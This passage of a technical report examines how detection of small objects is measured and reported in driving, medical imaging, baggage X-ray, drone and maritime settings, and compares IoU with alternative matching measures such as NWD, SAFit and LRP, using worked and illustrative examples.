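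Crowds may account for some of the gain. One missed person makes an image unsafe, so if a detector finds each person 90% of the time, independently of the others, 10% of images with one person will be unsafe, compared with 65% of images with ten people. A program could therefore predict unsafe images fairly well by recognising crowded scenes. Zimmermann and colleagues don't split their results by the size of the people, so it is unclear how well the method predicts misses of distant pedestrians.

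The method also works less well on unfamiliar kinds of images. In photographs with rain, snow or fog, recall among accepted images rose from 66.1% to 71.4%. Across six unfamiliar kinds of images, including cartoons, sketches and tattoos, average recall rose from 29.1% to 34.2%. The paper's conclusion gives a figure of 85% for new kinds of images, which contradicts its results.

### Crash investigations

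No official investigation found for this report attributes a crash to an object's small size in the image. In Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, an automated test car fatally struck a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across the road. According to the preliminary report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), quoted by Volk and colleagues, the software detected something but classified it first as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and finally as a bicycle. Investigators also examined the supervision of the safety driver and the company's safety culture, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations*.

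In January 2026, a driverless Waymo car struck a nine-year-old near a school in Santa Monica, California. The road safety regulator NHTSA says the child ran into the street from behind a double-parked SUV and, according to Waymo, had minor injuries. CBT News reports that, according to Waymo, the car detected the child immediately and slowed from 17 mph to 6 mph before the impact. Under the assumptions above, a car travelling at 17 mph needs about 12 metres to stop, and at that distance a child of that age would be more than 100 pixels tall. So the parked SUV is more likely to have been the problem than the child's apparent size. The NTSB's investigation was still open in April 2026.

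In October 2024, NHTSA began investigating four Tesla crashes that happened in poor visibility from conditions such as sun glare, fog and dust, according to a news report reproduced on thevergetoday.pages.dev (2024). One of the crashes killed a pedestrian.

Waymo recalled 1,212 vehicles after 16 reports of collisions with gates, chains and similar objects, according to CBS News's *Waymo recalls roughly 1,200 self-driving vehicles prone to hitting road barriers*. A thin object such as a chain can have a large bounding box but cover very few pixels. For a camera with a 1,000-pixel focal length, a chain 10 metres away that is 3 metres long and 2 centimetres thick appears 300 pixels wide but only 2 pixels thick. If the chain sags by 30 centimetres, it would count as a medium object under COCO's box-area limits.

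Still, in a letter to Waymo, NHTSA wrote that several of the collisions involved "clearly visible objects" that a competent driver would avoid. The cars also have sensors other than cameras, so the number of pixels an object covered may have had little effect on whether the car hit it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report*, which contains Waymo's account of the defect, lists the cause only as "NR".

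## Medical, baggage and aerial imagery: results reported by target size

Most small objects in road images look small because they are far away, and they look larger as the car approaches. A small brain tumour or a cigarette lighter in a suitcase, however, is physically small, and a closer view may not be available. Medical researchers commonly report detection by lesion size in millimetres or millilitres, along with the number of false alarms per scan. Researchers in baggage screening and maritime imagery more often use average precision and COCO's size bins.

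### Brain tumours under 5 millimetres

Brain metastases are tumours that have spread to the brain from a cancer elsewhere in the body. Weiss, Bousabarah and colleagues tested a program that finds and measures them in MRI scans (*Automatic longitudinal assessment of brain metastases improves detection of disease progression*, 2026). They used 158 scans of 40 patients, in which a neuroradiologist had outlined every lesion. Sensitivity is the medical term for recall.

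| Lesion diameter | Lesions | Found | Missed | False alarms | Sensitivity | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 mm | 206 | 136 | 70 | 29 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| 5 mm or more | 401 | 366 | 35 | 12 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| All | 607 | 502 | 105 | 41 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.87 |

Lesions under 5 mm make up a third of the total but two thirds of the misses. The program raised about one false alarm for every four scans, but that count excludes 41 other detections that matched no outlined lesion. Weiss and colleagues set these aside as deserving a second look from a neuroradiologist. If all 41 were false alarms, overall precision would be 0.86. If all were real lesions that the annotator had overlooked, precision would be 0.93 and sensitivity 0.84.

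Radiologists miss small lesions too. Two neuroradiologists read 50 of the scans without the program's help. Both found 279 of the 353 lesions, one alone found 59, and the other alone found 15. The 74 lesions that only one of them found had a median diameter of 3 mm, and 12 of these later grew by more than 20%. Their sensitivities, 96% and 83%, are probably overestimates, because the comparison counted only lesions that at least one of the two readers had found.

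*Deep learning-based image enhancement for improved black blood imaging in brain metastasis* reports human readers' results by metastasis size. On ordinary images, one reader found 100 of the 123 metastases under 5 mm and the other found 69. Of the 62 metastases measuring 10 mm or more, they found 57 and 53. Enhancing the images with software raised the readers' average sensitivity for the smallest group from 69% to 78%.

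### When the mix of sizes changes

Medical studies define "small" in different ways. *Impact of MRI sequence heterogeneity on deep learning–based segmentation of brain metastases* (2026) divides lesions at 0.4 millilitres, the volume of a sphere about 9 mm across. With its largest training set, sensitivity was 0.41 for lesions below that size and 0.88 for those above it, with 1.3 false alarms per patient. Overall sensitivity was 0.54, which implies that nearly three quarters of the lesions were below the 0.4-millilitre threshold.

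*Robust multicentre detection and classification of colorectal liver metastases on CT* (2026) instead divides lesions by volume into four equal groups. The program found 36 of the 120 smallest lesions (30%) and 118 of the 120 largest (98%), with 1.3 false alarms per scan. Equal groups avoid nearly empty bins, but their size limits depend on the dataset. The smallest group here includes lesions up to 0.8 ml, the volume of a sphere about 11.5 mm across. The IoU threshold of 0.025 was also far more lenient than COCO's. A detection that lies entirely inside a lesion passes if it fills at least a fortieth of the lesion's volume.

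Splitting results by target size can also reverse the impression an overall score gives. *A convolutional neural network for fully automated total metabolic tumor volume delineation* (2026) describes a program that outlines lymphoma, a cancer of the lymphatic system. Its developers tested it by cross-validation, in which no model is tested on scans it trained on, and then on 60 scans from an external dataset.

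| Lesion volume | Cross-validation: lesions | Sensitivity | External: lesions | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 1 ml | 4,491 | 56.0% | 169 | 63.9% |
| 1 to 10 ml | 3,103 | 82.9% | 352 | 76.4% |
| 10 to 100 ml | 1,020 | 92.8% | 142 | 91.5% |
| 100 ml or more | 357 | 97.8% | 50 | 92.0% |
| All | 8,971 | 71.2% | 713 | 77.6% |

The program had lower sensitivity on the external scans than on the first dataset in three of the four size groups. Its overall sensitivity was still 6.4 points higher on the external scans, largely because only 24% of the lesions there were small, compared with 50% in the first dataset. If the external scans had the same mix of sizes as the first dataset, their overall sensitivity would be 72.5%, a lead of 1.3 points.

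The precision figures have the same weakness as COCO's bins, where a wrongly sized box can count in a different bin from its object. In the external scans, the program outlined 490 regions of 0.1 to 1 ml, of which about 216 (44.1%) were correct, but it found only about 108 of the 169 real lesions of that size. The other correct regions must lie on larger lesions or share a lesion with another region. The F1 for small lesions, 0.522, therefore combines a sensitivity and a precision calculated from different sets of lesions.

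### Sensitivity against false alarms

These studies report sensitivity at different false-alarm rates, so their figures can't be ranked directly. A free-response curve addresses this by plotting sensitivity against the average number of false alarms per scan as the confidence threshold falls. Here is a made-up program tested on 100 scans with 50 large lesions and 50 small ones:

| Confidence threshold | False alarms per scan | Sensitivity, large lesions | Sensitivity, small lesions |
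|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.48 |
| 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.96 | 0.66 |
| 0.1 | 4.0 | 0.98 | 0.80 |

A hospital that tolerates one false alarm per scan can see that the program will miss about a third of the small lesions. Lowering the threshold from 0.3 to 0.1 would find seven more small lesions and one more large one, but also produce 300 more false alarms. Small-object AP does not provide this information.

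The free-response curve also avoids the problem that Hoiem and colleagues tried to solve with normalised AP, since the number of lesions of each size has little effect on sensitivity or on false alarms per scan. Both columns of sensitivity share one count of false alarms, so there is no need to classify each false alarm as "small" or "large", but the curve doesn't show which sizes cause the false alarms.

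Developers sometimes remove small detections to reduce the number of alarms. *Clinically aligned whole-body MRI segmentation of skeletal metastases via Supervised Anatomical Pretraining* compares three ways of training a program to find cancer in the bones. For lesions of at least 1 ml, the best sensitivity was 0.89, with 0.46 false alarms per examination. The 1 ml limit removes most false alarms, but it also excludes three quarters of the annotated lesions. The headline result therefore leaves out the sizes that are hardest to detect, as do results from driving benchmarks that set a minimum height.

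Comparing two programs at a single threshold each may not show which is better. *Evaluation of deep learning‐based methods for automatic detection and segmentation* (2026) compares programs for planning radiation treatment of brain metastases. U-Mamba (Bot) had a sensitivity of 0.796 with 2.46 false alarms per patient, and nnU-Netv2 had a sensitivity of 0.774 with 2.03. The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant, but nnU-Netv2 might have matched that sensitivity at a lower threshold, with no more false alarms than U-Mamba (Bot).

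False-alarm rates also depend on how much of the body a scan covers. A whole-body examination has many more places where a detector can make a mistake than a brain scan, so its rate of 0.46 false alarms per examination is not comparable with the brain scan's 0.26.

### What US regulators ask for

The US Food and Drug Administration, or FDA, covers all of this in *Computer-Assisted Detection Devices Applied to Radiology Images and Radiology Device Data* (2022), its guidance for companies that want to sell software that marks possible abnormalities for a doctor. The guidance applies to products for colon CT, lung CT and chest X-rays, among others. It recommends that companies report:

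- sensitivity and the false-alarm rate at each setting that a doctor can select, with false alarms counted separately for patients with and without disease
- separate results by lesion size, type and location where these affect performance
- free-response curves, and confidence intervals for every measure
- results under several matching thresholds, with plots of how performance changes as the required overlap changes

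The last point suits small targets, for which the choice of threshold matters most. The FDA does not require IoU either, and its list of common matching rules includes whether the centre of the mark falls inside the lesion. That test is sensible when the mark only has to direct a doctor's attention.

In the guidance, the FDA asks for enough cases to estimate performance in each important group, such as each range of lung nodule sizes. The groups need to be large enough for statistically significant results only if the company makes a specific claim about them. A company could therefore report a low sensitivity for small nodules with a very wide confidence interval and still follow the guidance. Companies may also add cases with small colon polyps to make a test harder, although the results may then differ from those in ordinary practice. In its companion guidance on studies with human readers,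 the FDA also recommends reporting results by lesion size, with confidence intervals that account for differences between readers as well as between cases.

These are recommendations, and companies may use other methods, but some related products face binding rules. The federal regulation for medical image analyzers, reproduced in FindLaw's *Medical image analyzer*, requires a summary of test results that includes analyses by "lesion and organ characteristics". The eCFR (2020), the government's online edition of federal regulations, has nearly the same clause for software that helps diagnose cancer. Neither clause explicitly mentions size.

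In April 2026 the FDA refused to exempt four types of radiology software, including these two, from review before sale. Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* reports that the petition argued radiologists would readily notice a change in performance by looking at the images. The FDA replied that a patient's true disease state may not be known until after the software has contributed to a wrong diagnosis. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* also lists variable performance between devices among the agency's reasons.

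### Baggage X-rays

An X-ray of a suitcase shows its contents overlapping, so a knife may appear behind a laptop and a charger. *DERA* (Michael, Alansari and colleagues, 2026) adds an edge-detection branch to GroundingDINO, and trains and tests the result on three collections of baggage X-rays. PIDray has 12 classes of prohibited item, CLCXray has five kinds of cutter and seven kinds of liquid container, and STCray has 21 classes. The paper uses COCO's size bins.

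| Dataset | Overall AP | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIDray | 75.2 | 14.0 | 61.6 | 73.7 |
| CLCXray | 65.6 | 31.6 | 39.4 | 71.1 |
| STCray | 11.7 | 7.5 | 15.1 | 16.7 |

On PIDray, the detector's overall AP is five times its AP for small items and higher than its AP for any of the three sizes. The overall score can exceed all three because it isn't their average. COCO's code averages over classes, and different classes can dominate different size bins.

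Suppose a test set has 190 large hammers with an AP of 0.90 and 10 medium ones with an AP of 0.30. It also has 190 medium knives with an AP of 0.90 and 10 large ones with an AP of 0.30. Each class has an overall AP of nearly 0.90 because almost all of its objects are the size that is detected well. Yet the medium and large scores are both 0.60, because each is the average of the two classes' APs at that size. A few objects of an unusual size for their class can therefore lower the score for a size bin.

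Michael and colleagues don't say how many small items each dataset contains, so the 14.0 could come from a few difficult objects or from thousands. They cite an earlier analysis by Isaac-Medina and colleagues that found a strong association between missed detections and small object size in this kind of image.

They also give no results for individual classes. This matters more for baggage scans than for photographs, where almost any object can look small if it is far away. In a baggage scan, an item's apparent size depends mainly on its real size, so a problem with small items will largely be a problem with particular classes, such as lighters. An overall AP can hide this. If a detector had an AP of 82 for eleven of PIDray's twelve classes and 0 for lighters, its overall AP would be 75.2, the same as the score in the table.

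The overall score also understates the improvement for small items. Compared with the original GroundingDINO, the new detector raised AP on CLCXray by 7.5 points for small items, 4.5 for medium and 2.5 for large, but by only 1.6 overall. Airport staff would still need to know how many blades the detector misses at a given number of false alarms per bag, which none of these scores measures.

### People seen from drones

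In *UAV-Based Human Body Detector Selection and Fusion for Geolocated Saliency Map Generation*, Rudol, Doherty and colleagues (2024) describe a system in which several drones search for missing or injured people and combine their detections on a map. They name small object size as the first difficulty and attribute it to flight altitude and the camera. In an image from a camera pointing straight down with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, an adult lying on the ground is 34 pixels long from 50 metres up and 17 from 100 metres. A standing person seen from above might be only 5 to 10 pixels across.

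In the first phase of a search, the drones fly a fixed pattern that covers the whole area, and they may film each place only once and briefly. The video may also lose detail when it is sent to a computer on the ground. Rudol and colleagues tested detectors on video compressed to 50 kilobits per second, which leaves visible blocks in the picture. A common compression method works in blocks of 16×16 pixels, and the person seen from 100 metres is about 16 pixels long.

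Recall by size would help rescuers choose an altitude. Flying at half the height doubles a person's length in pixels but halves the width of the strip that the camera covers, so the search takes about twice as long. If a detector finds 90% of people who are 34 pixels long and 50% of those who are 17 pixels long, one low search is better than two high ones, which take the same time and would find 75% if their misses were independent. If recall at 17 pixels were 70%, two high searches would find 91% and the choice would hardly matter. Small-object AP can't be used to make this choice, because both sizes fall into the same bin. Rudol and colleagues mention choosing detectors by expected object size as future work.

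### Ships near and far

A ship's crew needs to know about other vessels while they are still far away. *WUTDet* (Liang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) contains 100,576 images taken from a vessel in the waters around Zhoushan, China, with 381,378 labelled ships. By COCO's size limits, 35% of the ships are small, 43% medium and 22% large. The only class is "ship", so differences between classes can't distort the comparison between size bins as they can in PIDray.

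They tested 20 detectors. These results are for four of them, one at two input sizes:

| Detector | Input size | Overall AP | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEIM-D-FINE-S | several | 71.8 | 56.7 | 73.1 | 88.4 |
| YOLOX-S | 640×640 | 67.6 | 50.0 | 69.5 | 86.0 |
| YOLOv8-S | 640×640 | 62.5 | 33.5 | 69.1 | 87.2 |
| VMamba-T with Faster R-CNN | 1333×800 | 60.0 | 34.5 | 66.0 | 82.1 |
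| VMamba-T with Faster R-CNN | 640×640 | 43.9 | 3.7 | 56.1 | 81.1 |

YOLOX-S and YOLOv8-S are almost equal on medium and large ships, but YOLOX-S is 16.5 points better on small ones. Input size has a much larger effect, as the last two rows show. Most of the original images are 1,920 pixels wide, so a ship 30 pixels wide shrinks to 21 pixels at the larger input and 10 at the smaller. With the smaller input, AP for small ships falls from 34.5 to 3.7, while AP for large ships falls by one point.

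Liang and colleagues conclude that detectors based on transformers, a type of network that relates distant parts of an image to each other, are better at finding small ships. However, the transformer detectors used several input sizes while most of the others used only 640×640, so input size may account for some of the difference. One transformer detector, DAB-DETR-R50, scored only 6.3 for small ships.

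The paper divides small ships into three groups when it describes the dataset, with cuts at 12×12 and 20×20 pixels, but it scores them as one group. It reports average recall, the mean recall over COCO's ten IoU thresholds, only for ships of all sizes together. The average recall of 29.4 for Hyper-YOLO-S must be wrong, because the model's AP is 63.1 and AP can't exceed recall by that much. Liang and colleagues take the low recall as a sign that the model misses many ships, but it is more likely a misprint.

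In images taken at sea or on the road, objects of very different real sizes can cover the same number of pixels. Medical scans record their physical scale, so a 5 mm lesion measures 5 mm on every scanner, but the number of voxels it covers depends on the scan. The lesion appears in about five images if the slices are 1 mm thick and in two or three if they are 2 mm thick, so its size in millimetres doesn't fully describe how hard it is to detect.

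### What counts as one case

A program can find every patient with cancer and still miss most of the tumours. A program that finds only the largest of 20 metastases in one brain has detected the patient but only 5% of the lesions. The comparison of programs for radiation treatment found no significant differences in sensitivity by patient, but sensitivity by lesion ranged from 0.689 to 0.796. Sensitivity by patient may be enough for deciding whom to examine further, but sensitivity by lesion matters more for radiation treatment, which has to target each tumour.

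Treating each counted lesion or object as an independent case can make a result look more certain than it is. In the test by Weiss and colleagues, the program found 136 of 206 lesions under 5 mm. If these were 206 independent cases, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would be about 59% to 72%. But each patient had about four scans, and a lesion was counted again each time it appeared. If every lesion appeared four times and the program either always found it or always missed it, there would be only about 50 independent cases, and the interval would widen to about 53% to 79%. The true interval is probably between these two.

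Small groups give wide confidence intervals even without repeats. The 30% sensitivity for the smallest liver lesions, based on 120 cases, has an interval of roughly 23% to 39%. The group with the fewest cases isn't always the one with the smallest targets. The external lymphoma scans had only 50 lesions of 100 ml or more, so the 92% sensitivity for that group has an interval of about 81% to 97%.

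WUTDet's test set has 37,996 labelled ships, but the number of different ships must be far smaller, even though Liang and colleagues removed images that looked too similar. They kept one video frame every 1 to 5 seconds, so a ship 2 kilometres away, approaching at 10 metres per second, could appear in 40 or more frames before it passed. The margins of error are therefore wider than the tiny ones that 37,996 different ships would give.

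One remedy is the bootstrap, a resampling method that the FDA suggests for free-response curves. An analyst draws patients at random from the test set, with repeats allowed, keeps all of each patient's lesions together, and recalculates sensitivity. Doing this thousands of times gives a spread of results that reflects the number of patients rather than lesions. For ships, the analyst would draw whole voyages instead of patients.

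## Comparisons of other measures and ways of reporting

An error of a few pixels lowers IoU much more for a small box than for a large one, so several researchers have proposed other ways to compare boxes. Another approach is to keep IoU and publish more detailed results.

### Wasserstein similarity

Wang and colleagues, who counted the training anchors on AI-TOD, treat each box as a two-dimensional Gaussian, a blurred spot densest at the centre of the box. They reason that the middle of a tiny box mostly contains the object and the edges mostly contain background. For a box of width *w* and height *h*, the Gaussian has standard deviations of *w*/2 and *h*/2.

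The Wasserstein distance measures how far the contents of one spot would have to move to turn it into the other. For two boxes with centres (*x*₁, *y*₁) and (*x*₂, *y*₂), it is the square root of:

*W*² = (*x*₁ − *x*₂)² + (*y*₁ − *y*₂)² + (*w*₁ − *w*₂)²/4 + (*h*₁ − *h*₂)²/4

Wang and colleagues convert this distance, which is in pixels, into a score between 0 and 1. They call it the normalised Wasserstein distance (NWD), although a higher value means a better match:

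NWD = e^(−*W*/*C*)

They set *C* to the average object size in the dataset, which is 12.8 pixels for AI-TOD.

Suppose a detector draws a box of the right size around an 8×8 object but puts it 4 pixels too far right. The predicted and true boxes share 32 pixels and together cover 96, so the IoU is 0.33 and the prediction fails at a threshold of 0.5. *W* is 4, so NWD is e^(−4/12.8), or 0.73, and the prediction passes at the same threshold. If the box is 8 pixels too far right, it only touches the edge of the object, so its IoU is 0, but its NWD is still 0.54.

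Wang and colleagues list "scale invariance" among the advantages of NWD, meaning that a 4-pixel shift gives the same score at every object size. Le Jeune and Mokraoui (2023), in *Rethinking Intersection Over Union for Small Object Detection in Few-Shot Regime*, use the term differently, to mean that IoU stays the same when both boxes are enlarged by the same factor. With *C* at 12.8 and a threshold of 0.5, NWD allows a shift of 8.9 pixels for any object. That is more than the width of an 8-pixel object but 9% of the width of a 96-pixel one. For sideways shifts at this threshold, NWD is more lenient than IoU for objects narrower than about 27 pixels and stricter for wider ones.

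NWD is also useful in training. When Wang and colleagues used it instead of IoU to match anchors to objects, the AP of Faster R-CNN on AI-TOD rose from 11.1 to 16.1. AP was still based on IoU, so lenient scoring can't explain the gain. The result suggests that a shortage of training candidates matters more for AI-TOD's tiny objects than it seemed to on COCO.

### SAFit: new numbers, similar ranking

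Ying, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Visible-Thermal Tiny Object Detection*, introduce RGBT-Tiny, a set of paired colour and thermal drone videos in which over 81% of the objects are smaller than 16×16 pixels. They also propose scale adaptive fitness (SAFit), which relies more on NWD for small objects and more on IoU for large ones:

SAFit = *s* × IoU + (1 − *s*) × NWD, where *s* = 1 / (1 + e^(1 − √*A*/*C*))

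*A* is the area of the object. The two measures have equal weight when √*A* equals *C*, which users can set to suit their data and which need not be the constant in NWD. The weight of IoU never falls below 27%, even for the smallest objects. With both constants at 12.8, the three measures give these scores for an 8×8 object:

| Predicted box | IoU | NWD | SAFit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right size, 2 pixels to the right | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
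| Right size, 4 pixels to the right | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| Right centre, 16×16 pixels | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Right size, 8 pixels to the right | 0.00 | 0.54 | 0.32 |

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Small Object Detection in Complex Backgrounds*, scored their new detector and twelve others on RGBT-Tiny with both IoU and SAFit. These are six of them:

| Detector | AP, IoU | AP, SAFit | AP at 0.5, IoU | AP at 0.5, SAFit |
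|---|---|---|---|---|
| New detector | 21.4 | 40.1 | 45.4 | 57.7 |
| DiffusionDet | 19.7 | 38.4 | 42.4 | 55.7 |
| TOOD | 13.0 | 27.9 | 30.3 | 43.5 |
| Deformable DETR | 12.3 | 28.2 | 30.9 | 45.4 |
| YOLO | 10.0 | 24.3 | 26.7 | 37.7 |
| CMA-Det | 5.5 | 18.9 | 16.1 | 40.9 |

SAFit nearly doubled the new detector's AP but hardly changed the ranking by AP. Only Deformable DETR moved up, from tenth place to eighth, and the new detector led DiffusionDet by 1.7 points with either measure.

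The change was larger at the single threshold of 0.5. With IoU, CMA-Det was last, 10.6 points behind YOLO, but with SAFit it was 3.2 points ahead of YOLO. The difference between the two scores suggests that CMA-Det's boxes are close to many objects without fitting them well, which neither score indicates by itself.

### Which boxes people accept

Le Jeune and Mokraoui tested how well several measures agree with human judgement. They collected more than 3,000 ratings from 75 people, who were shown a true box and a randomly placed one and asked to rate the second from 1 to 5. When a small and a large box had the same IoU, people rated the small one higher. According to *Humans disagree with the IoU for measuring object detector localization error* (2022), annotators who check boxes often accept ones with an IoU below 0.5, and not only for small objects.

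The rank correlation with the ratings was 0.674 for IoU and only 0.550 for NWD. NWD's correlation may be lower partly because the study included large boxes, for which NWD falls quickly with each pixel of error. SIoU, which Le Jeune and Mokraoui propose themselves, had the highest correlation, 0.701. It raises IoU to a power slightly below 1 for small boxes, which increases their score. They chose its settings to fit human ratings, so its small lead over IoU is not independent evidence that it matches ratings better.

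With those settings, an SIoU threshold of 0.5 corresponds to an IoU of 0.43 for an 8-pixel object and 0.48 for a 96-pixel one. By this estimate, people are only a little more lenient about small boxes than about large ones. NWD is much more lenient than people are, because a box can pass without overlapping the object.

### Measuring from centre to centre

*MVA 2025 Small Multi-Object Tracking for Spotting Birds Challenge* (Kondo, Ukita and colleagues, 2025) reports on a contest to track birds in drone videos. A tracker must find each bird and give it the same identity number from frame to frame. The usual score, HOTA, combines detection accuracy with identity consistency, and uses IoU to match boxes. The contest's score, SO-HOTA, replaces IoU with e^(−*D*/*S*), where *D* is the distance between the centres of the two boxes and *S* is the average object size in the dataset. It averages the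 results over 19 thresholds, from 0.05 to 0.95.

| Team | SO-HOTA | HOTA |
|---|---|---|
| DL Team | 50.6 | 36.7 |
| zhwa2003 | 46.2 | 31.8 |
| elsalabA | 43.9 | 28.6 |
| sgm | 43.7 | 32.8 |
| xmba15 | 40.5 | 28.9 |

On the private test videos, ranking by HOTA would have moved sgm up from fourth place to second and elsalabA down from third to fifth. On the public test videos, the two scores gave the same order. Loose boxes may explain why elsalabA did worse with HOTA, since in the team's own tests its detector's AP fell from 0.59 at an IoU threshold of 0.5 to 0.13 at 0.75.

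SO-HOTA does not account for box size, so a box ten times too wide gets a full score if its centre is right. The lowest threshold also allows a centre to be off by three times the average object size. Kondo and colleagues also somewhat overstate the case against IoU. Two boxes of equal size overlap until their centres are a full box width apart, but they write that the overlap ends beyond half a width.

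Other researchers use different distance limits. *TOGBench* (2026), a benchmark for artificially generated aerial images, allows a distance equal to the square root of the object's area. *On Detection Reliability for Small Object Segmentation* (2026) allows 5 pixels, but only for one of the two kinds of detector in its results table. Precision and recall for the other kind were calculated by the detectors' own software, so the rows aren't directly comparable.

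A simpler option is to keep IoU and lower the threshold. *MQCODet* (2026) reports AP for pedestrians seen from drones at IoU thresholds of 0.25 and 0.50. It also splits the results at 0.50 into finer size bins, with cuts at 8, 12 and 20 pixels, so readers can see how they depend on size without learning a new measure.

### Infrared targets

Programs that detect small infrared targets usually mark individual pixels instead of drawing boxes. Researchers commonly count a target as found if the centre of a marked patch lies within 3 pixels of the target's centre. They report the share of targets found and the "false-alarm rate", which is the total area of unmatched patches divided by the total area of all images.

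*Rethinking Evaluation of Infrared Small Target Detection* (Pang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) points out that this rate gives large false patches too much weight and small ones too little. On IRSTD1k, one of the paper's three datasets, the program MSHNet has a false-alarm rate of 11.5 per million pixels, or about 0.76 pixels in each 256×256 image. If its false patches average 4 pixels, that is one false alarm in every five images. If they average 40 pixels, it is one in every 53. The rate is the same in both cases, although the difference would matter a lot to an operator.

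Pang and colleagues also propose a new matching rule. It first pairs patches and targets with an IoU above 0.5, then pairs any that remain if their centres are within 3 pixels. They applied both rules to the same output of 14 programs. In one test, programs trained on IRSTD1k had to find targets in another dataset, NUDT. Under the new rule, the share of targets counted as found rose from 76.9% to 85.7% for MTU-Net but only from 82.0% to 83.2% for SeRankDet, which put MTU-Net ahead.

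Pang and colleagues' combined score, hierarchical IoU, multiplies TP/(TP + FP + FN) by the average IoU of the matched targets. On IRSTD1k, MSHNet has the best overall pixel IoU but ranks third on the combined score, with 0.549 against 0.557 for DNANet. Such a small difference could be chance. Multiplication also hides the cause of a low score, since 0.9 × 0.6 and 0.6 × 0.9 give the same result. They therefore also break down the errors, separating, for example, missed targets from false detections caused by background clutter.

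### When is a lenient measure justified?

A lenient measure can raise a score without the detector finding anything new. A developer who switched from IoU to SAFit could report an AP of 40.1 instead of 21.4 for the same boxes. Lenient matching also makes a randomly placed box more likely to count as correct. Suppose a 640×512 image contains 50 well-separated 8×8 objects and a detector draws an 8×8 box at random. At a threshold of 0.5, the box has about a 0.25% chance of counting as correct with IoU and about a 4% chance with NWD.

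But a rough position is enough for many alarms. If a search drone flies 100 metres up and its camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a box that is 4 pixels off is only 40 centimetres off on the ground.

Developers should choose the allowed position error to suit the task, before they see the results. The evaluation rules for nuScenes, a collection of driving data, do this by matching detections to objects at distances of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres on the ground. *Auto-Labelling-Based Domain Transfer for 3D Object Detection on a Bicycle-Mounted LiDAR Platform* (2026) follows those rules. It also reports counts of true positives, false positives and misses at one confidence threshold and a distance of 2 metres, because missing a pedestrian or cyclist is more dangerous than a false alarm.

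### Misses, false alarms and loose boxes

The localisation-recall-precision error (LRP) that Oksuz and colleagues propose keeps IoU but separates the different kinds of error. At a given confidence threshold and an IoU threshold of 0.5, it is:

LRP = (sum of (1 − IoU)/0.5 over the true positives + FP + FN) / (TP + FP + FN)

A perfect detector scores 0, and one with no correct boxes scores 1. Oksuz and colleagues report three components alongside the total: the average of 1 − IoU for the correct boxes, the share of boxes that are false, and the share of objects missed.

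For the street photograph in the first section, with all six boxes kept, the correct boxes have IoUs of 0.88, 0.81, 0.68 and 0.57. There are two false positives and one miss, so LRP is (2.12 + 2 + 1)/7 = 0.73. Its three components are 0.27 for loose boxes, 0.33 for false positives and 0.20 for misses.

Oksuz and colleagues also use LRP to choose a confidence threshold for each class. In the photograph, LRP is lowest, at 0.71, when the threshold is 0.60, whereas F1 is highest when the threshold is 0.25. The higher threshold discards the box on car D, whose IoU is 0.57, because LRP penalizes such a loose box almost as much as a miss. Small objects often have loose boxes, so thresholds based on LRP could remove correct detections good enough for an alarm.

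The components are useful even when the total isn't. On COCO, versions of RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN have the same mAP (39.8) and the same false-box component (0.255). RetinaNet's correct boxes are slightly tighter (0.161 against 0.168), but it misses more objects (0.462 against 0.436), so a rescue team would probably prefer Faster R-CNN.

### Recall by thirds

*WasteBench* (Bekhouche, Zidi and colleagues, 2026) compares detectors on six waste datasets. For the best detector on each dataset, it sorts the test objects by their share of the image area and splits them into three equal groups. It reports recall for each group at a confidence threshold of 0.25 and an IoU threshold of 0.5.

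| Dataset | Scene | All objects | Smallest third | Middle third | Largest third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TACO | litter outdoors | 0.475 | 0.257 | 0.456 | 0.713 |
| UAVVaste | drone images | 0.797 | 0.702 | 0.816 | 0.875 |
| IWHR-Floater | rivers and lakes | 0.865 | 0.780 | 0.895 | 0.919 |
| ZeroWaste-f | conveyor belt | 0.803 | 0.724 | 0.829 | 0.858 |
| WaRP-D | conveyor belt | 0.841 | 0.799 | 0.865 | 0.859 |
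| SortWaste | conveyor belt | 0.942 | 0.901 | 0.959 | 0.965 |

The first row shows that the detector misses about three in four of the smallest litter items. TACO's test images contain 651 objects, 217 in each size third, so the gap between 0.257 and 0.713 is unlikely to be due to chance. By these figures, the smallest third accounts for 47% of the misses, whereas Bekhouche and colleagues write that small objects account for most of the misses in such scenes.

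The size limits depend on the dataset, as they do for the four groups of liver lesions, so the objects in TACO's "smallest third" may be quite different in size from those in SortWaste's. The table also leaves out false alarms.

Small size may not be the only reason for the low recall on TACO. When Bekhouche and colleagues split the same objects by how crowded their images are, recall falls from 0.704 in the least crowded third to 0.255 in the most crowded. But objects may also look smaller in crowded images, for example if the photographer stood farther away. Separating the two effects would require splitting the objects by size and crowding together.

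### A sample report

For a detector that people will use, the results could be reported as in the made-up table below. The test set has 4,000 images from a road camera, and the detector runs at the input size and confidence threshold it will have in service. The developers chose the threshold using different images.

| Class and height in pixels | Objects | Found at IoU 0.5 | Recall (95% interval) | Found, centre inside object's box | False alarms per 100 images |
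|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian, under 16 | 1,200 | 300 | 0.25 (0.23–0.28) | 540 | 10.0 |
| Pedestrian, 16 to 32 | 1,500 | 1,050 | 0.70 (0.68–0.72) | 1,140 | 4.5 |
| Pedestrian, over 32 | 2,000 | 1,880 | 0.94 (0.93–0.95) | 1,900 | 1.5 |
| Cyclist, under 16 | 12 | 3 | 0.25 (0.09–0.53) | 5 | 1.0 |
| Cyclist, 16 to 32 | 90 | 54 | 0.60 (0.50–0.70) | 60 | 0.6 |
| Cyclist, over 32 | 240 | 216 | 0.90 (0.86–0.93) | 220 | 0.4 |

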